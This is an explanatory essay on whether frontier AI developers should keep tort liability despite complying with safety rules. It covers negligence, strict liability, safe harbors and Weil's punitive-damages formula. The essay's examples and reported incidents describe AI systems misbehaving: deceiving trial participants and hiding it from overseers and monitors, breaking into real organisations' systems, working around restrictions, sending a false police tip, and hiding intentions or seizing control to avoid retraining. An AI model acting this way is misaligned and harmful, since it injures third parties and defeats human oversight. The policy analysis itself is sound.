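# Liability scholars' case against safe harbors for frontier AI developers

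## Tort liability and what a safe harbor would change

Legal scholars in the United States disagree about whether an AI developer that followed every applicable safety rule should still have to pay if its model causes a disaster. Some want compliance to shield the developer from liability. Others, including Gabriel Weil of Touro University, would hold the developer liable anyway, and Weil would do so even if it had taken all reasonable care. The dispute centers on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

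Tort liability is the duty to pay for wrongful harm to another person. It does not arise from a contract, and the victim enforces it through a private lawsuit. Car crashes, medical malpractice and a punch in the face are all torts. Courts made most of this law case by case, so a victim can sue an AI company without waiting for a legislature to act. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, describes tort liability as always present in the background unless a law explicitly says otherwise. A safe harbor is such a law. It protects a developer from some or all liability if the developer meets stated conditions, such as certification or published safety reports. How much a victim loses under a safe harbor depends on what they could have won without it.

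### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the form of tort liability that most clearly covers AI developers today. On a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil listed its five elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant failed to take reasonable care.
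- **Factual cause:** the harm would not have happened without that failure.
- **Proximate cause:** the harm was a foreseeable enough result for the law to charge it to the defendant.
- **Injury:** the plaintiff suffered actual harm, usually to body or property.

Duty of care is seldom the obstacle to a negligence claim against an AI developer. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung pointed out in Lawfare that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. That includes third parties harmed by an AI system they neither bought nor used.

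Most of the argument is about breach, and it usually starts from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand reduced the owner's recovery for the sinking, using a formula in which P is the probability of an accident, L the size of the loss and B the burden of adequate precautions. Failing to take those precautions is negligent if B < P × L, that is, if their burden is less than the expected harm they would have prevented. Hand applied the test narrowly, holding that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours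 of daylight.

In principle, the negligence calculation applies to large precautions too, such as keeping a model off the market for six months, where the burden is the value lost by waiting. But Weil expects courts not to do that calculation, and to ask only whether the developer omitted an available technique that would have prevented the injury. His evidence, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is how courts treat drivers. If someone driving an SUV runs a person over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether the driver needed so large a vehicle. By the same reasoning, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone then bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to run a huge scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

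The claim that courts will apply a narrow negligence inquiry to AI is a forecast. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that courts keep the inquiry narrow out of habit, not because formal doctrine requires it, and that how existing law will apply to AI is fairly indeterminate. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe developers as exposed to liability for negligence in "developing, storing, or releasing" their systems, which could cover the decision to release a system at all. If judges apply negligence that broadly, it would achieve much of what Weil wants from a stricter rule.

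### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however much care they took. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. A related rule covers wild animals, so someone whose pet tiger bites a neighbor must pay for the injury however sound the cage was. Strict liability extends only to foreseeable harms that result from what makes the activity dangerous.

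Weil argues that courts could classify training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous without much change to doctrine, if they accepted his view of the risks. He doubts they will do so unprompted, because he expects judges to find it odd to group a kind of software development with explosives. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained that a judge would decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous because that is a question of law, while juries decide questions of fact, such as whether a defendant breached its duty of care.

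A product liability claim against an AI developer would probably work much like a negligence claim, even though lawyers commonly call product liability strict. It is nearly strict for manufacturing defects. If one car in a million leaves the factory with a bad brake line, the maker pays, whatever it spent on quality control. The AI equivalent would be something like shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), which few people worry about. A failure to warn also counts as a defect, but developers can meet most such claims with disclaimers. A plaintiff is more likely to claim that the design was defective, and typically has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. The court weighs the safety gained against any increase in price or loss of performance, which is close to Hand's comparison. The plaintiff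 doesn't have to prove that any person was careless, which can help with evidence, but if nobody yet knows how to build a safer design, the claim fails just as it would in negligence. Product liability law may also not apply at all, because courts have usually treated pure software as a service, and the rules cover only commercial sellers of mass products.

### What compliance counts for today

A developer that has met a safety standard can already tell the jury so, but under the majority rule compliance does not by itself prove reasonable care. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces this rule to an 1892 Supreme Court case about a railroad crossing, in which the railroad could still lose even though it had taken every precaution the statute required. The Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of case law from the American Law Institute, adopted the rule. Under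 the second Restatement, a defendant that obeyed the rules can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Under the third Restatement's volume on products, compliance with a safety statute or regulation is properly considered in deciding whether a product is defective, but does not settle the question. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, published on NMOneSource, compliance with government rules or industry standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive."

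A few states give compliance less weight than that. In late 2023, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court broadly barred evidence of compliance from product liability cases, according to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*.

Industry custom has a similar status, which matters for AI because developers write many of their own standards. Under the third Restatement, as quoted in H2O's open casebook *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, following custom is evidence of care, but a jury can still find negligence. Medicine is an exception, because the profession's custom sets the standard. The classic case on the general rule is *The Tj Hooper*, another of Hand's. Two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 each lost a barge in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither heard the forecasts that would have sent a prudent master into shelter. Only one towing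 line supplied its tugs with receivers, but Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A federal statute required a radio transmitter for summoning help, but Hand found that it had no bearing on a receiver for weather reports.

A plaintiff can cite *The T.J. Hooper* against a developer that says every competitor did the same. The case would not help much where nobody in the field has a solution, because Judge Hand relied on the fact that the radio receivers the tugs lacked were already on sale, cheap and reasonably reliable.

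Breaking a safety rule affects a negligence case much more than keeping one. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Geistfeld uses an extension of Hand's formula to defend this difference, which critics call unfair to companies that comply. Suppose a product creates two risks, with expected harms PL₁ and PL₂, and the regulator considered only the first, requiring a precaution that costs B₁ because B₁ < PL₁. A company that skips the precaution has failed even this limited comparison. But the regulation is only a minimum, because a company that takes the precaution may still have neglected a more expensive one that was worth its cost against both risks together, where B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂.

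Geistfeld argues that courts should treat regulatory compliance as a complete defense if the regulator weighed every risk that the tort duty covers and rejected the precaution the plaintiff proposes, provided that technology, costs and knowledge of the risks have not changed since. The defendant has to prove that these conditions are met. A 1991 American Law Institute study found few if any cases in which such a defense had barred liability. Cars and air travel, for example, are under extensive federal safety regulation, and Weil said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that liability mostly applies on top of it, without safe harbors.

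### Five strengths of protection

Legislatures can give compliance more weight than courts do, to varying degrees. Suppose a developer releases a model after completing every test and report that a safety statute requires, and a freight company uses the model to schedule deliveries. To speed up a shipment, the model breaks into a chemical depot's control system and disables an alarm. Chlorine escapes and injures 40 neighbors, whose losses total $20 million. Monitoring software costing $150,000, which the statute does not mention, would have stopped the intrusion. Before release, a careful engineer would have put the chance of such an accident at 2 percent. The expected harm was therefore $400,000, so the software was worth buying under Hand's test.

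| Protection | What happens in court | Who bears the $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs compliance against the missing software | The developer, if the jury finds negligence |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes reasonable care unless the neighbors disprove it | The developer, if their proof is strong enough; otherwise the neighbors |
| Complete defense | Proof of compliance defeats the claim | The neighbors |
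| Immunity | The judge dismisses the suit against the developer | The neighbors |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state tort claim | The neighbors, unless Congress gives them another remedy |

If the neighbors lose their case against the developer, they may still have a claim against the freight company or the depot, depending on how far the safe harbor extends.

The presumption changes less than it seems to, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove breach. Colorado has enacted one for products that comply with federal or state safety rules. According to Geistfeld, its effect is to make the plaintiff show that the regulator did not settle the whole safety question, whereas ordinarily the defendant must show that it did. The neighbors might do this with testimony that the statute's drafters had not considered monitoring software.

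A complete defense and an immunity both leave injured plaintiffs uncompensated, but plaintiffs can learn more under a defense. The developer must prove that it complied with the safe harbor's requirements, so plaintiffs can examine and dispute its test records. An immunity can end the case before they see those records. In 2005, Congress gave gun makers and dealers broad immunity of this kind from suits over crimes that other people commit with their products.

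Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, ranks last because no state can undo it. A state legislature can repeal its own immunity, and a state court can decide how much weight to give compliance, but a valid federal statute overrides both. Weil told AXRP that judges sometimes infer preemption without an express provision, either because state tort law conflicts with a federal scheme or because the scheme seems to occupy the whole field. A federal safety law that doesn't mention liability might therefore still protect developers from it. The usual remedy is a savings clause, which states that the new law leaves existing liability in place.

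Now suppose the monitoring software did not exist and no other known technique would have stopped the model. If Weil is right about how courts treat breach, the neighbors lose in every row of the table, including the first. Under strict liability the developer would pay, and a presumption of reasonable care would not help it, because liability would no longer depend on care. Only the last three protections could shield it from liability.

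### The scholars and their positions

Weil teaches law at Touro and is a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Harvard Law School's notice for a talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He worked on climate policy before AI, and he treats the danger to third parties much as an economist treats pollution, as a cost that the company causing it should bear. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability together with punitive damages, money awarded on top of compensation, for risks of catastrophes too large for any court to remedy. Weil accepts that safety regulation can be useful so long as it does not displace liability.

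Opposition to a compliance defense predates frontier AI and requires neither strict liability nor any change to negligence law. Geistfeld cites Clayton Gillette and James Krier, Michael Green, Robert Rabin and Carl Tobias, who between 1990 and 2008 pointed to flaws in regulation as a reason to keep an important role for tort suits. Green studied prescription drugs, perhaps the most heavily regulated products in the country, and still thought it unwise to grant complete immunity based on federal approval. Richard Ausness and colleagues, Lars Noah and Richard Stewart instead wanted courts to give compliance more weight, largely because they thought agencies were better equipped than juries to set safety standards.

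Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung do not fully belong to either camp. They see tort law as a way to fill gaps until frontier AI is regulated, and they worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. They suggest that one possible model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear plant operators and requires them to carry insurance. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees on all three points.

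In a law review article, Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks. He thinks no change in liability rules can adequately fix this. The problem is probably worst under negligence, where a company's own memo about a known danger can be the plaintiff's best evidence of breach.

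## How strict liability and punitive damages would price catastrophic risk

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, and punitive damages for the risk of catastrophes too large for it to pay for.

Weil gave AXRP an example of how far the interests of a developer and the public can diverge. A company has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use for American lives, puts the expected loss at $80 billion, and the company would bear almost none of it.

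Strict liability closes part of this gap. A developer that must pay for accidents nobody yet knows how to prevent has a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait six months for better ones. But this works only if a court can collect the money, which it can't do if everyone is dead or the legal system has stopped functioning. Even if the courts survive, a disaster that kills a million people would bankrupt the company long before it had paid in full. Weil calls such harms practically non-compensable, or uninsurable, and thinks they probably make up most of the expected harm from AI.

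The line between insurable and uninsurable harm is uncertain. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that insurance policies usually covered at most about $10 billion, although the paper uses a threshold of $1 trillion. He would set the threshold low at first and raise it for developers that prove they can insure more. If a company could buy a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count toward punitive damages.

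### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil would make developers pay for the risk beforehand, in warning-shot cases. A warning shot is a harm that shows a catastrophe could have happened but is small enough for the developer to pay for. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The company presumably thought the system was safe, since it deployed it, but it had no good reason to be confident that any failure would be this small.

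Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **S** is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- **N** is the total uninsurable harm to expect from the developer's conduct, meaning the cost of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
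- **CT** is the total compensable harm to expect from the same conduct.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. N, the expected harm from that catastrophe, is then $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered one hundredth of the compensable harm, and the elasticities cancel out because there is only one kind of injury, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. Weil also proposes diverting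 part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

The elasticities matter when a system causes several kinds of harm. Suppose the same system makes billing errors, and the expected harm from these equals that from the injuries to participants. Preventing the deception would reduce the catastrophic risk proportionally (EP = 1), while preventing the billing errors would hardly reduce it (EP = 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion of N and the overbilled customers about $330 million.

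Weil defines CT as expected harm, but then writes that juries need only estimate the harm the system has actually done, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after a failure. The drug-trial figures also divide by actual harm. The two readings give the same result only if the accident was certain to happen. The following check, which is not Weil's, keeps N at $2 billion and varies the chance, at the time of deployment, that the trial would go wrong.

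| Chance of the accident | Expected harm (CT) | Award per plaintiff | Total award | Expected payment | Expected payment if courts divide by actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $1 million | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $2 billion | $200 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |

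If the accident had only a 10 percent chance, nine in ten developers who took this risk would never face a lawsuit, so the tenth has to pay for all of them. Dividing by the $10 million of harm that occurred would charge the developer a tenth of what it should pay. It would also reward the wrong precautions, because cutting the chance of the accident from 10 percent to 1 percent would cut the developer's expected bill by nine tenths even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same. Under the correct reading, a developer that makes the accident rarer without making the catastrophe less likely saves nothing in punitive damages, which is what Weil intends.

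However, the correct reading can produce awards that nobody can collect. The $20 billion in the second row is twice the $10 billion that Weil gives as the upper limit for insurance policies. With N at $2 billion, the award for any warning shot with less than about a one-in-five chance of happening would exceed that limit. A rich developer could pay more from its own assets, but it would need $200 billion for an accident with a 1 percent chance. If it could pay only $10 billion, its expected payment would be $100 million, a twentieth of N. The scheme therefore works best when warning shots are fairly likely or catastrophic risks are fairly small.

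### Insurance that rises with capability

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy a potentially dangerous model. The required coverage would depend on the capabilities they expect before training and those they measure before deployment. A regulator could set it by estimating the worst harm the model could do. A developer could go ahead only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital from investors to insure itself. Courts can't impose such a requirement, so it would need legislation. Weil still included the insurance requirement in the framework when speaking at Harvard Law School in February 2026.

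Damages deter only people who expect to pay them, and some developers may underrate the risk. On the podcast AXRP, Weil gave the example of Meta, where the prominent researcher Yann LeCun did not really believe in existential risk from AI. Insurers lose money if they underrate a risk, so Weil expects them to be more cautious. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that insurers may not know what developers should avoid either.

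Insurance can't replace punitive damages. An insurer with a $10 billion policy loses at most $10 billion in a $1 trillion catastrophe, so a 0.2 percent chance of one adds about $20 million to the fair premium, or 1 percent of the $2 billion in expected harm. The premium would reflect the rest only if the insurer expected to pay punitive awards, and some states do not allow insurance against punitive damages.

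### Limits on punitive damages

Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil describes recklessness as roughly gross negligence. A developer that had taken reasonable care would therefore not owe them, even under strict liability. Weil argues that the main reason to have punitive damages is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, which can be true even when conduct is neither malicious nor reckless. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s for cases in which wrongdoers often avoid being sued. Courts did not take their advice, and Weil told AXRP not to expect them to take his. One reason may be that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which suits recklessness better than accidents.

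Weil also sees no way for judges to drop the malice requirement for punitive damages only for AI, though they could declare AI development abnormally dangerous without affecting other industries. A state legislature could drop the requirement for AI alone. Weil concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he thinks that could change if they begin to consider bans or moratoria on AI, because liability would seem mild by comparison.

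The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution limits punitive damages, and no state statute can override it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award on $1 million of compensation, and indicated that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid. The ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1, or 2,000 to 1 if the accident had a 10 percent chance. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and harm to such people makes up nearly all of N. The jury may still consider the danger to them when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was.

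Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. The best known is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. *TXO* is closer to Weil's proposal than he suggests when he writes that there is no precedent for punitive damages based on unrealized risks. But the defendant had acted in bad faith, unlike a careful AI developer. Weil also argues that a statute would put companies on notice, which is much of what due process requires. Notice would help justify a high ratio, but it would not obviously overcome the objection based on *Philip Morris*.

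### How a jury would estimate the risk

Weil suggests that juries estimate N by relying on experts who have run model evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, the experts would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that it is capable of doing so, and another to estimate the probability that it would if it were capable. They would then multiply the two probabilities by the size of the harm and add up the results. The total is a minimum for N, because the experts will have missed some scenarios.

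The estimate has to be the one a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the model, given what the developer knew or should have known. So Weil says that evaluators should not raise their estimates just because an accident later occurred. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that juries are better placed than regulators because they have seen how a system failed. On AXRP, he said that the failure can show what the developer should have known, but that a jury should be careful not to read too much into it.

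Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough if juries don't consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That is right in principle, but the estimates could vary enormously. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction makes N $8 billion, and a one-in-100,000 chance makes it $800 billion. Qualified experts could easily disagree by that much. Also, in almost every state, damages for a death leave out the value of the person's life to that person, so on a literal reading, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but would like statutes to change the rule.

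The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula for damages, partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Damages would grow with the number of items that a system met on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and many of the items too vague to answer yes or no. He would welcome a simpler version of his own formula if its inputs were easier to estimate, but does not think the technical work is advanced enough yet.

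### Rare and suppressed warning shots

The scheme depends on developers expecting that a warning shot will probably come before a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that it would fail for uninsurable risks that give no such warning. The worrying case is a system capable enough to hide its intentions until it can succeed. Weil told AXRP that even dangerous systems might reveal themselves early, because they have narrow goals, don't mind being caught, or try to seize control too soon for fear that retraining will change their goals, but he doesn't know how common such failures will be. The scheme can work without an actual lawsuit if developers are worried enough about one, but they need some reason to worry.

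Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. If tests show that a model deceives people, training away the deception that the tests found is cheaper than holding the model back until researchers understand the cause. In a comment on the *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* post, Weil answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on elasticity, so that the largest awards apply to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

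As written, though, the formula can only move punitive damages from one kind of accident to another. If a system causes only one kind of compensable harm, EP equals EA and the ratio is 1, no matter how weakly that harm is linked to catastrophe. In that case, the growth of awards as accidents become rarer discourages suppression, but only until the awards exceed what the developer can pay.

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of what early warning shots look like. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia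 unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A false tip can waste detectives' time and distress a family, but it is hard to see who could show bodily injury or property damage.

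A plaintiff could also cite earlier break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. At one, they took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according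 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Near misses of some kind therefore seem common enough, but the injuries look small. Suppose one of the hacked companies spent $50,000 on investigation and repairs, and a court let it recover that amount as its only compensable harm. Even if the accident had been certain, an N of $2 billion would make punitive damages 40,000 times the compensatory damages.

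The parties would also dispute elasticity. Anthropic regards the July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had told the models that they had no internet access. On that view, the obvious precaution was to close the connection, but doing so might do little to reduce the danger from a model in public use. A plaintiff could answer that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that its target was a real company.

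Victims may not know they have a claim. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not noticed the intrusions. If only half of all warning shots lead to a successful suit, the developer will expect to pay N only if each award doubles again. Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure is also more serious here than in ordinary negligence cases. Anthropic found the July incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and a company that expected a $2 billion judgment for each incident it found would have a strong reason not to look for them.

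### Sharing the cost among developers

Another way to deal with uncollectable harm is to increase the amount that victims can collect. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for it, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might approximate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty funds that pay claims when an insurer fails. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety techniques, since a rival's accident could cost them money.

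This approach does not need a warning shot, a change in the law of punitive damages or an estimate of N. The money would also go to people injured in the catastrophe, whereas Weil's punitive damages go to victims of a smaller accident. One danger is that each developer will take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He allows that keeping that company solvent may sometimes be better, such as when it is close to a major safety breakthrough.

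Pooling liability among developers would cover only some catastrophes. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The frontier developers together might be able to pay the first amount, but not the second. Weil, replying to a reader who suggested joint liability among everyone responsible for an AI system, estimated that it would raise the largest collectable harm less than tenfold, and it would do nothing about disasters that leave no working courts. Shared liability also takes effect only after a court has held the first company liable, and Friedman acknowledges that the other developers have little to fear if courts rarely do that.

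## Why compliance with safety standards should not end liability, and the replies

Most objections to a safe harbor apply even where negligence is the only claim available, and some come from scholars who think Weil relies too much on tort law.

### Rules that cannot yet make a model safe

Compliance is good evidence of safety only if the rules are good enough. Weil grants that regulators know how to keep nuclear plants safe. He thinks nobody can yet do the same for arbitrarily capable AI systems, and that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability would ensure their safety.

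METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, published some evidence on this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

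A law that protected any developer with a published risk report would therefore have protected Anthropic because of a document that outside reviewers found inadequate. The protection would also become harder to justify as models became more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

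This supports only part of Weil's claim. The October review was fairly lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's own report and covered one company. It also suggests that outside experts can recognize weak evidence, so a regulator could withhold protection until the evidence improved. Weil's premise is a strong argument against a safe harbor that developers earn by publishing reports, but a weaker one against a safe harbor that requires an independent body to be satisfied that the model is safe. However, a very capable model might not qualify for that second kind of safe harbor for years.

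Ignorance about safety is also a reason to regulate first. Tort law relies on each company's own estimate of its risks, so the companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate the danger. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A safety rule binds a company whatever it believes about the danger. But the paper doesn't conclude that obeying the rule should end liability, only that legislatures are entitled to make that choice and should be careful about it.

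### Precautions that are not on the list

A safe harbor can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that power companies will use to balance their grids. The developer has met every requirement in the statute, but there is still a 2 percent chance of a failure that starts fires and destroys $500 million worth of homes. A month's trial alongside human operators, with the model given no control, would cut the chance to 0.4 percent, but the statute doesn't mention such a trial. It would cost $3 million and reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million, so it is well worth doing.

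The table gives the developer's expected cost, on the assumption that a developer that ran the trial would not be found negligent.

| Rule | Without the trial | With the trial | Does the trial pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, if victims win half of such cases | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care, if victims win a quarter | $2.5 million | $3 million | No |
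| Complete defense or immunity | $0 | $3 million | No |

The trial is no longer financially worthwhile once victims win fewer than 30 percent of cases, so even a rebuttable presumption can remove the incentive for it if the presumption is hard enough to overcome.

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) made a related criticism of a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 1047 did not offer a safe harbor. It required developers to have cybersecurity protections, a shutdown switch and a written safety protocol, among other duties, and penalized those that neglected them. Weil supported these duties but objected that the bill made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it set out. He wanted developers to focus on making their systems safe rather than on doing what would keep the state attorney general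 from proving a violation. He also objected that a developer would not violate the bill if it reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model lacked hazardous capabilities.

The list in SB 1047 was partly open-ended, because developers also had to follow industry best practices and their protocols had to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. Weil replied that a violation would be extremely hard to prove if nobody had thought of a better safety strategy at the time. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung similarly worry that conditional liability shields could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

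How much incentive a safe harbor removes depends on how broadly courts apply negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's forecast that courts will overlook the decision to release a model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers had instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. If Ramakrishnan is right, victims have more to lose from a safe harbor than Weil's forecast implies.

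Supporters of limited liability reply that exposure to lawsuits suppresses useful products. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, observes that vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and internet communications developed with some protection from tort suits. Ramakrishnan explains that the problem could be serious for general-purpose models because their developers capture only part of the benefit they create. Suppose that answering a question about safe doses of a medicine is worth $10 to the public, earns the developer $1 and causes $2 in expected harm. Under strict liability the developer loses $1 by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence it owes nothing, because answering was justified.

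Weil would deal with this by subsidizing AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer given a general subsidy would still save money by refusing, so its choice would not change. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answers, and he doubts that any legislature could design one. This is a good argument against applying strict liability to everything a model does, but a much weaker one for a safe harbor, because negligence law already allows a developer to take justified risks.

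Ball would also keep some liability. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he would protect developers when users misuse their models, but not when the developers are at fault. For example, he thinks xAI should be liable if one of its models escaped during internal testing and began scamming people.

### Who decides what reasonable care requires

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, note that good safety practices already count as evidence of reasonable care. But if compliance with an industry standard is conclusive, the people who write the standard decide what care requires, and a jury can no longer disagree. Many of those people work for the companies that the standard would protect. Even if they act in good faith, competition gives them a reason to choose standards that are cheap to meet. A legislature that grants protection in advance is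 also approving standards it has not seen.

Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit that shows what a jury might consider if there were no safe harbor. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google product. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, that the model passed, and that a published scorecard shows the results. Under present law, a jury can weigh the scorecard against evidence of haste, but if completing tests and publishing the results qualified a developer for a safe harbor, the scorecard might be enough to end the case.

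Independent reviewers would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. According to Ramakrishnan, former employees of the frontier labs founded many of the leading testing organizations and make up much of their staff, and the organizations depend on the labs for access to models. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review but did not use it, and METR says its conclusions did not change before publication. Reviewers can evidently publish criticism on such terms, but they would face more pressure if their approval could save a company billions of dollars in damages.

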